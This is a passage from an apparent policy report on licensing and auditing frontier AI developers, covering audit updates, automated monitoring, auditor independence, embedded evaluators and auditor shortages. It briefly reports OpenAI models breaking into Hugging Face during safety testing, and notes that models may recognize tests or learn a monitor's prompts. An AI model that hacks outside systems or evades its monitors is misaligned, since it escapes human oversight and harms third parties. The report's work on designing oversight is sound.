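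A developer watching for changes in its own products would miss these events, or might prefer not to report them. The licensing body is better placed to collect reports of new attacks and tools and tell auditors which certificates to review again. It could start with certificates whose listed conditions are affected by a new attack or tool, since reviewing every certificate after every discovery would soon use up the auditors' time.

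Incidents should also lead to a new assessment, because they show that something the auditor relied on has failed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. A certificate tied only to public release would not have covered those models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. Manheim and colleagues note that several groups have proposed auditing unfinished models during training.

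That would bring auditors in earlier but make their work harder. An unfinished model may change again within days, so the auditor would need to look mainly at who can use it, what it can access and what would make the developer stop training. A full audit could wait until the developer wants to use the model widely inside the company.

### Checking between audits

Auditing everything as often as the fastest-changing parts require would be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated systems would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a model's responses through its public interface or the settings of its safeguards.

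An automated monitor could send a model the same set of harmful requests every day and raise an alarm if the model began to answer more of them. This might reveal a broken safeguard within hours, whereas a yearly audit could take months to find it. But 20 measures checked daily, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would produce about 73 false alarms a year. Staff would have less time for audits if they investigated every alarm, but would eventually miss a real problem if they stopped.

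A monitor also detects only problems that somebody has thought to measure. Developers may learn which requests it sends, and the requests may enter a model's training data. Auditors would have to replace some of the requests regularly and keep the replacements secret. Continuous access creates another security risk, because anyone who took over the monitor might gain a permanent view into the developer's systems.

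Auditors also need checking between license renewals. Short proficiency tests with new faults would show which teams had kept up. If each team spent three days on a new case every quarter, it would lose 12 working days a year, or about 5% of its time. Detecting outdated methods is worth that time, but only if failure has a consequence, such as losing the right to lead audits in that specialty until the team passes.

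### A standing board for audit standards

Someone has to decide when criteria and tests should change. Manheim and colleagues argue that one-time efforts to write AI standards have failed because nobody has the job of maintaining the standards afterward. In 2025, they doubted that the existing standards would still be sufficient a year later. As new standards accumulate beside old ones, no group has the authority to declare any of them obsolete, and companies can choose among them.

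The proposed solution is an audit standards board, a permanent body that brings together developers, auditors, regulators and the public. It would issue general principles and update the more detailed guidance under them, and specialists could turn that guidance into specific tests. It would consider not only finished models but also how companies make them and whether their staff take safety seriously.

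The closest model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which gives guidance when new accounting questions arise. This suggests that a standing board can work, but it is weak evidence that one can keep up with AI, because accounting changes more slowly than frontier models. Manheim and colleagues also give the less encouraging example of digital securities, where regulation and standards have not kept pace with new uses and risks even though the US National Institute of Standards and Technology routinely updates its cryptography standards.

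Manheim and colleagues want the public, including people whom AI has harmed, to stay involved in the board's work, because companies could otherwise use the board to approve their existing practices. But each round of consultation delays the board's guidance. They also warn that rules that change can easily become inconsistent. For urgent dangers, a board could issue temporary guidance that expires after, say, six months unless the board completes a full consultation. This would give auditors a quick answer and limit how long a hasty mistake stays in force.

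Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding, structure and governance to a future coalition, along with the question of whether it should accredit auditors or only publish standards. They accept that a board would not by itself prevent capture. An earlier version of California's SB 813 included a similar body, a commission that would have reviewed standards every year, but legislators dropped it.

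### Evaluators who are already falling behind

Faster audits need people, time and computing power, and existing evaluators are short of all three. Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

METR's description of its own work shows why a few days may not be enough. A time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. The runs take a day in theory, but the process typically takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. METR has also left some well-known models unmeasured, recently including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. At two weeks each, one team testing the 30 yearly releases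 in the earlier staffing example would need 60 weeks.

Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding for it against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before the company paid for any testing, and each would lose much of its value as soon as somebody else discovered and fixed it.

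A licensing law could solve part of this problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that developers allow testing voluntarily, which means evaluators have to "stay on their good side". A law could guarantee a minimum testing period and adequate access, and make developers pay for the computing power. It could not make the tests run faster or stop models from recognizing them. Quarterly audits would also take roughly four times as much work as yearly ones unless most of them covered only what had changed.

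Evidence that auditors keep using outdated checklists is thinner, and mostly indirect. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, says that the perceived lack of a clear standard makes some auditors hesitant to audit AI at all. Such auditors may be equally reluctant to depart from an old checklist. Following the accepted procedure is also easier to defend than replacing it if something goes wrong. The US government's facial recognition testers, mentioned earlier, show that even specialists can be slow to change what they look for.

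*Compact* advises auditors to treat criteria as a starting point rather than a checklist, and to adjust them to the system being audited. It acknowledges that different auditors may then reach inconsistent results, and recommends using recognized frameworks, including ISO standards, to limit this. But those frameworks are among the slowest documents to change. A shared file would be a more current way to keep auditors consistent. They would have to record each new test they used and each old test they abandoned, with their reasons. The licensing body could then ask an auditor why it was still using a test that all the others had dropped.

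### What a well-staffed agency could do

An agency with enough specialists could copy most of these remedies. If a law let it amend a technical list without a full rule-making procedure, it could draft changes in one month and publish them every three months, as in the example of the audit criteria. Its requirements would then be no older than the auditors'. The speed would come from that legal power, which a legislature can give to either body.

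Manheim and colleagues prefer independent boards to agencies that constantly try to change their requirements, but one of their examples supports using an agency. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration publishes letters that explain how its existing requirements apply to new situations. An AI agency could use such letters to tell developers that a duty to prevent cyberattacks covers a newly discovered method of attack. A letter cannot normally create a new duty, so this works only if the original rule is broad enough to cover the new method.

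An agency can also put an update into effect more easily than a licensing body can. When an agency changes a test, every developer faces the new requirement on the same day. A licensing body with 50 auditors has to tell all of them, make sure they understand the change, and find out which ones have ignored it. If ten of them take six months to adopt a new test, developers who want an easier audit can seek out those ten in the meantime.

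If the law gives them the authority, auditors can refuse to certify a model the day after they find an unfamiliar danger, which is faster than anyone could revise a written requirement. Agency inspectors could do the same under an equally broad duty, but the agency would then be relying on expert judgment rather than on frequently rewritten rules.

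## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

The power to refuse a certificate is useful only if the auditor is willing to displease the developer. Developers can gain influence over auditors in several ways:

- Fees: an auditor who expects to lose a client after an adverse report has a financial reason to write a kinder one.
- Choice of auditor: even if the fee is fixed, a company can pick the auditor it expects to be lenient.
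- Consulting: a firm may earn far more from advising a company than from auditing it.
- Access: a company can give less information, time or computing power to an auditor who has embarrassed it.
- Staff: auditors may hope to work for the company, or may be examining the work of former colleagues.
- Shared outlook: people with the same training and friends may overlook the same problems without any pressure.
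- The expertise standard: companies that help to define expertise can define it in a way that excludes their critics.

A public agency mostly avoids the conflicts of interest that arise when companies choose and pay their own auditors. But its staff can still take jobs in the industry or come to share the industry's outlook.

No single remedy solves all of these problems. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it still needs their permission to study unreleased models. A law that changed only who pays auditors would leave that dependence in place.

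### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. With invented figures, an adverse report carries a 40% chance of losing a client worth $5 million in future profit. Leniency is then worth 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million. An auditor who cared only about money would report the fault if

chance of detection × penalty > value of leniency.

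If the oversight body detects 5% of lenient reports, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. If it detects 25%, anything above $8 million is enough. Other arrangements change the value of leniency itself:

| Situation | Value of leniency | Penalty needed at 5% detection | Penalty needed at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit client worth $5 million | $2 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| The same client also buys consulting worth $20 million | $10 million | $200 million | $40 million |
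| A fixed long-term appointment cuts the chance of losing the client to 10% | $0.5 million | $10 million | $2 million |

Large penalties cannot fully replace frequent checks, because an auditor can lose only what it has. If a research group is worth $10 million, a $40 million fine threatens it no more than a $10 million fine would. To deter the group, the oversight body would have to detect at least 20% of lenient reports ($2 million ÷ $10 million). A large accounting firm could pay the full fine, but the partner who signed the report might bear little of it.

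The calculation also assumes that auditors know when they are being lenient. Earlier research by Max Bazerman and others suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Penalties do little to deter auditors from a bias they do not notice.

### A trial of a different way to pay auditors

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The scheme had many of the protections that AI lawmakers are now considering, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed degrees in specified subjects and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors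 who filed inaccurate reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit reports were largely unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that could cost 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Independent inspectors repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the reports falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would look plausible and attract little attention.

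The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 plants kept the old system, while the other 233 had a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
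- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditor's reports across the two, so better auditors had not just replaced worse ones. Certified auditors with the same training told the truth more often when they had less reason to lie, so a stricter test of competence would probably not have solved Gujarat's problem.

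A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest AI audits may have less effect if developers face no consequences for failing them.

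The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though some weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could undermine the higher fee by bribing the auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. And random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work. Paying auditors better also does not help with companies that avoid the audit altogether, and about 30% of plants under the new system filed no report in either year, much as before.

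The method would transfer best to the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat. That team could rerun a random 20% of an auditor's hacking tests on the same version of a model. If the auditor had falsified one result, it would have a 20% chance of being caught, and the penalty in the earlier example would have to exceed $10 million. If it had falsified five results and the second team selected each test independently, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and a penalty of about $3 million would be enough.

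But a lenient auditor could report every score correctly and still conclude that weak safeguards are adequate. Another expert might disagree without being able to prove that the conclusion was dishonest. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm here, since they would earn the most by predicting what the second team would say. If that team used outdated methods, auditors would have a reason to use the same methods.

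### When customers can go elsewhere

Competition among many auditors, which supporters of private auditing often want, may make them more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed.

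The state restricts what stations can charge, so they have little room to compete on price. They can compete by being lenient instead, although this is illegal and exposes other people to more pollution. The study was observational, but its results fit the evidence from Gujarat, where those who wanted to pass also chose who tested them.

For AI, this complicates the goal of having a large and varied pool of auditors, which Brundage and colleagues want because it would bring in more expertise and different methods. If developers choose their own auditors, every new firm also gives them another chance to find a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In Gujarat, the usual price of an audit often didn't cover the cost of taking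 every measurement.

### When employees certify their own company

The relationship between auditor and company was even closer in the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. The manufacturer still pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they check compliance. This gives the agency access to engineers who know a new aircraft better than any outsider could.

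Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticized the delegation system for creating inherent conflicts of interest. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

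Flying became very safe over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so the case does not prove that delegation always fails. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended the practice in 2020. Congress kept it too, but required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and banned companies from interfering with their work. Delegation failed in this case partly because the people with the best access to information had the most to lose by passing on bad news.

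### Few clients and a small profession

AI auditors are unlikely to be employees in this formal sense, but the frontier industry is so small that they may become almost as dependent on the developers they audit. In other fields, a client's fees often raise concern once they reach 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. With two such clients, it would get half from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work.

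An auditor's other work with a company can also create a conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator that works inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was by then the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A critical report by Accenture could therefore damage a product that its own business partly relies on.

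Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. It acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's payments would probably fall far below a 10% threshold, but Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, might depend on them much more. A rule about fees should therefore apply to the unit that performs the audit as well as the whole firm.

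Many people who could audit frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, because developers often pay staff partly in shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. These rules would be hard to apply because former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and an ordinary index fund may hold shares in a developer or one of its investors.

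Auditors also depend on developers for the models and often for the computing power to run them. An auditor cannot buy an unreleased model elsewhere. A developer could slow an unwelcome investigation by leaving a technical fault unrepaired, and nobody could easily tell whether it did so on purpose. A legal right to access would help most if it came with deadlines and a public body that could settle disputes within days.

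### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposed bringing auditors even closer to the companies they audit. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors followed.

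Amodei's reason was that company disclosure has limits. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei writes in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who works in the building can ask about what the company left out.

There is a strong technical case for auditors working closely with the companies they audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because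 it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organization GovAI, takes a similar view. It recommends that developers start by letting evaluators in to examine how they monitor AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It adds that having evaluators work inside the company improves security, because they can see sensitive material under stronger controls.

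Critics fear that the evaluators will become part of the company. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks soon find it hard to criticize people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Neither offered evidence from AI companies, where the practice was too new to have produced any. The warning has some support from the pressures inside Boeing and from Short and colleagues' finding that factory audit teams reported fewer violations if a member had audited the same supplier before.

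The comparison with banks also overlooks that bank supervisors work for a public authority, which pays them and can punish the bank. A bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings. Amodei's evaluators would initially be there by the company's invitation, under a contract. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further by including embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, which could make their presence compulsory.

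The right to publish is also limited. Amodei said that evaluators could publish their findings, but that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It could not redact a finding merely for being unfavorable. Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Unfavorable findings can easily overlap with material Anthropic may redact, since the evidence for them will often be proprietary.

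OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access shortly after Amodei did, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The staff will study training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits on access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but considers the agreements well short of Altman's promise.

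A four-month stay gives evaluators less time to become friends with the staff. But they may soon need the company's consent to return, which restores some of the pressure that a long appointment removes. It might be better to guarantee the auditing organization access for several years while replacing the people on site every few months. A colleague who has never worked at the company could review their conclusions. Nobody has tested this arrangement with AI developers, and each new group would need time to learn the company's systems.

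Embedding evaluators can fail even if they don't become friends with the developer's staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims. This gives them a concrete task, but a developer could avoid being proved wrong by making only modest claims. Evaluators would also need the freedom to point out important claims that the developer should have made but didn't.

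### The dispute over effective altruism

The argument about who should do this work has become partly political. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has put much of its effort into reducing AI risks.

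One of the outside investigators who led the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and that former developers are well qualified to judge what models can do.

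The critics make two different complaints. Close ties to a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make one too severe. An evaluator could have both problems, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A marriage or a change of job shows a potential conflict that the organization should disclose and manage, but it does not show that anybody altered a finding. The Christiano case also shows why auditors should update their disclosures during and after an investigation, since a declaration at the start could not have mentioned a later appointment.

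An outlook that auditors share with the companies they audit is harder to regulate than financial ties. A licensing body should not ask auditors about their beliefs, and excluding everyone connected with effective altruism would remove many of the people who have studied severe AI risks the longest. The licensing body could instead assign a second team with a different background to review the most important judgments, since an accountant and an AI safety researcher may each notice something the other takes for granted.

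If ordinary businesses replaced the existing evaluators, they would bring their own ties to developers. Companies such as Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluate AI for their clients and may want developers as customers or partners. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have strong incentives to exaggerate faults and learn each other's secrets.

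### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Few of the usual protections have had a rigorous test, even outside AI:

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | Evidence | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees, repeat checks and accuracy pay together | Fees and choice of auditor | A randomized trial by Duflo and colleagues | Few auditors can replace one another |
| Payment by investors or insurers | Fees | Limited comparisons in credit ratings | The payer may not bear the worst losses |
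| Rotation | Familiarity | Mixed | A new team has to learn complex systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Movement of staff | Common practice, untested for AI | Knowledge soon becomes outdated |
| Limits on consulting | Other income | Common practice, untested for AI | Large firms already have commercial ties |
| Disclosure of ties and contract terms | Several, indirectly | Some support from financial auditing | Readers may have no alternative auditor |
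| Publication rights | Control of access and findings | Early voluntary examples only | Some evidence is dangerous to publish |

Pooled fees deserve the most attention because they were part of the only package here with experimental support. If developers had combined annual revenue of $50 billion (an invented figure), a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $50 million a year. The amount should not depend on the result of an audit. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any payment model because the evidence is so limited, but they want progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026.

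Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Suppose a public body can choose from eight licensed organizations. If three have conflicts of interest with a developer and only two of the other five can assess biological risks, the body can only draw from those two. The developer could cultivate good relations with both. Random assignment would still prevent the developer from dismissing an auditor after a bad report, which may be the more valuable protection.

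Insurers might be better payers than the audited companies, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. Evidence from Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, supports changing who pays. Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it has to cover. If a policy pays at most $100 million and an accident causes $1 billion of harm, the insurer bears only a tenth of it.

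Short and colleagues' research on factory audits gives some support for rotation, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports. A new auditor still wants to please the client if the client also chooses the next auditor. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

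Cooling-off periods for people leaving an AI developer make auditors more independent but their knowledge less current. If AI capabilities double every seven months, they will double about 3.4 times during a two-year wait. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible exception, in which recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties to the developer. The rule could be stricter for auditors who want to join a company they have audited, because an auditor who has to wait a year loses a job offer but none of the knowledge the audit needs.

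Publication rights may be the easiest protection to obtain now. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and METR used a similar right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. Neither right lets an auditor publish everything it knows, but each makes it harder for a company to present restricted access as a full examination. GovAI proposes adding detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A fixed schedule would also make a missing report a public warning.

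These protections don't stop developers from influencing the expertise standard. Developers are already writing principles for outside assessments and paying to build the capacity to carry them out. If most future auditors learn their methods from programs that developers fund, a licensing body may treat familiarity with a developer's methods as proof of skill. The licensing body could reduce this risk by publishing who proposed each requirement and who would profit from it, and by admitting anyone who finds the planted faults in a proficiency test, whatever method they use.

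## Finding enough qualified auditors

Admitting anyone who finds the planted faults helps only if enough people can find them. A demanding standard reduces the number who qualify, and a legal deadline may arrive before more people have trained. The government then has to postpone the audit requirement, exempt some companies, or approve auditors it would otherwise reject. Illinois may soon face this choice, because Governor Pritzker has signed SB 315 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). A newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist."

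### Rare skills and large numbers

The size of the shortage depends on which companies the law covers. The table compares audits of frontier developers with audits of deployers, meaning companies that use AI systems in their work, such as an employer with hiring software. The figures are illustrative and assume 44 working weeks a year.

| | Frontier developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 10,000 |
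| Audits of each company per year | 2 | 1 |
| People per audit | 12 | 3 |
| Weeks per audit | 8 | 2 |
| Person-weeks per year | 1,152 | 60,000 |
| Full-time auditors | about 26 | about 1,360 |

If the work divides equally among the six areas of the competence matrix, the 26 people needed include only four or five full-time specialists in each area. If a developer hired two specialists from one area, almost half of that area's work would go undone. If all six developers wanted an audit in the same two months, the audits would require 72 people at once.

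The estimate may also be too low, because it allows only 96 person-weeks for a full audit. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered only one danger, while Apollo's six-person, four-month project at OpenAI will take roughly 100. If a full audit took twice as much work as the table assumes, the country would need about 52 frontier auditors.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would require auditors to have even rarer expertise. It defines acceptable risk reduction as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to judge the benefits as well as the risk, and few people can estimate either with much confidence.

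Audits of deployers need skills that many more people could learn. The difficulty is training well over a thousand of them before the law takes effect.

### The Pentagon's assessors

The US Defense Department has recently tried to build a workforce of about that size. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. For years, the department had mostly let contractors report their own compliance. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an official review in 2022 found violations at all ten research contractors it examined. From November 10, 2026, many contractors would have needed an assessment by an accredited private firm to compete for certain contracts. Certificates would generally have lasted three years.

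The department estimated when it wrote the program's rules that about 80,000 contractors would need this level of certification. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and 290 of those assessors could lead an assessment. A lead assessor needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

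The department had not decided what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials told GAO that the matter was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program, whose purpose was to verify that contractors were following the rules.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the requirement. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were not enough assessors to meet the November deadline (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, supported the suspension and said the shortage was raising prices. Contractors went back to assessing themselves, with some government checks.

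But the main reason for the suspension was the cost to small businesses, and assessors' fees were a small part of that. CSIS reports that the Pentagon expected a small company to spend about $102,000 on its first assessment, including $31,000 for the assessment firm. With the security improvements a company might need, the total could reach about $594,000, of which the firm's fee would be about 5%.

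Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, argues in *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) that there was no shortage. It counted 1,013 certified assessors in June 2026. Assuming that half of the possible assessment teams were unavailable and that each of the others could complete two assessments a month, it estimated a monthly capacity of about 405 assessments. Only 279 companies received certificates in June. Summit 7 concluded that most contractors were not ready for an assessment because they had not yet met the security requirements.

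Both sides may be right. There were probably enough assessors for the contractors who were ready in June 2026, but far too few for everyone the program would eventually cover. Certifying 80,000 contractors every three years would take about 2,200 assessments a month, more than five times Summit 7's estimate of capacity.

By August, there were more than 1,100 certified assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms. That is over 70% more than eight months earlier, which suggests that a country could train 1,360 auditors for deployers within a few years. But people train for this work because they expect companies to need them. The Cyber AB warned that the assessment industry could not survive another long pause, so postponing a requirement because there are too few auditors may make the shortage worse. In October, the department's task force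 outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The number of assessors is also a poor measure of their quality. The Defense Department's inspector general examined 11 of the 48 firms authorized by September 2023 and found that two had never signed the required agreement and code of conduct, according to ExecutiveGov. The inspector general recommended checking employment records to confirm that a firm's assessors really worked there (DoD OIG, 2025).

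A large workforce is also harder to keep current. GAO notes that the program still uses the 2020 version of the federal security standard, although a new one came out in May 2024. Once the department adopts new rules, updating the training and exams could take up to another year. An AI licensing body with a thousand auditors could face the same delay, and a method for testing models might be out of date before all of them had learned it.

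### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has had a similar shortage of notified bodies, private organizations that member states authorize to assess products before sale. A 2017 regulation tightened the rules for medical devices and required every notified body to qualify again. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. In 2023, the EU postponed the final deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. About 50 notified bodies had qualified by 2025.

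The EU's postponement was better designed than the Pentagon's suspension. Manufacturers could use the extra time only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September of that year. Notified bodies therefore knew work was coming and had a reason to hire. But devices approved under the older, weaker rules can stay on sale for years.

The EU's AI Act needs fewer outside assessors because it lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, including software for hiring and credit scoring. It requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval. This keeps demand for assessors manageable, but most high-risk systems will get no independent check before they reach the market. Notified bodies that assess both medical devices and AI may still be overloaded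 in 2028, when the AI rules for regulated products take effect a few months before the last medical-device deadline.

### The market for AI auditors

There is no comparable count of people who can audit frontier models. The 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market contributed an average of about £1.9 million each to the economy in 2024, so many are probably small. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. But that growth would probably help audits of deployers more than audits of frontier models.

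Specialist evaluators have much less money than the companies they study. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding program. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation. The UK government gave the team that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, which shows that a government can use public money to create a serious evaluator fairly quickly.

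Evaluators also have to compete with developers for staff. In an extreme example, Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses, although Meta disputed how common such offers were. Suppose a specialist earns $900,000 a year at a developer and $300,000 at an auditing organization (invented figures). Matching the developer's salary for 26 frontier auditors would cost an extra $15.6 million a year. The 0.1% levy on developers' revenue in the earlier example would more than cover this, since it would raise $50 million.

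Higher pay may not add many auditors at first, because some recruits would come from public institutes that need them just as much. Besides pay, developers can offer early access to the newest models and the computing power to study them. An auditing organization would need guaranteed access of its own to make the work as interesting.

### Comparing the remedies

Governments have several ways to close the gap, and each affects the quality of audits differently:

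| Remedy | Shortage it mainly reduces | Likely effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Phased duties | Numbers | Audits stay rigorous, but some companies go unaudited for longer |
| Provisional licenses | Numbers | Depends on how closely experienced auditors supervise |
| Consortia | Rare skills | Better specialist work, but one person's mistakes can affect several audits |
| Public auditors | Rare skills | Fewer conflicts of interest, but weak audits if posts stay empty |
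| Training funds | Both, after several years | Better if the courses stay current |
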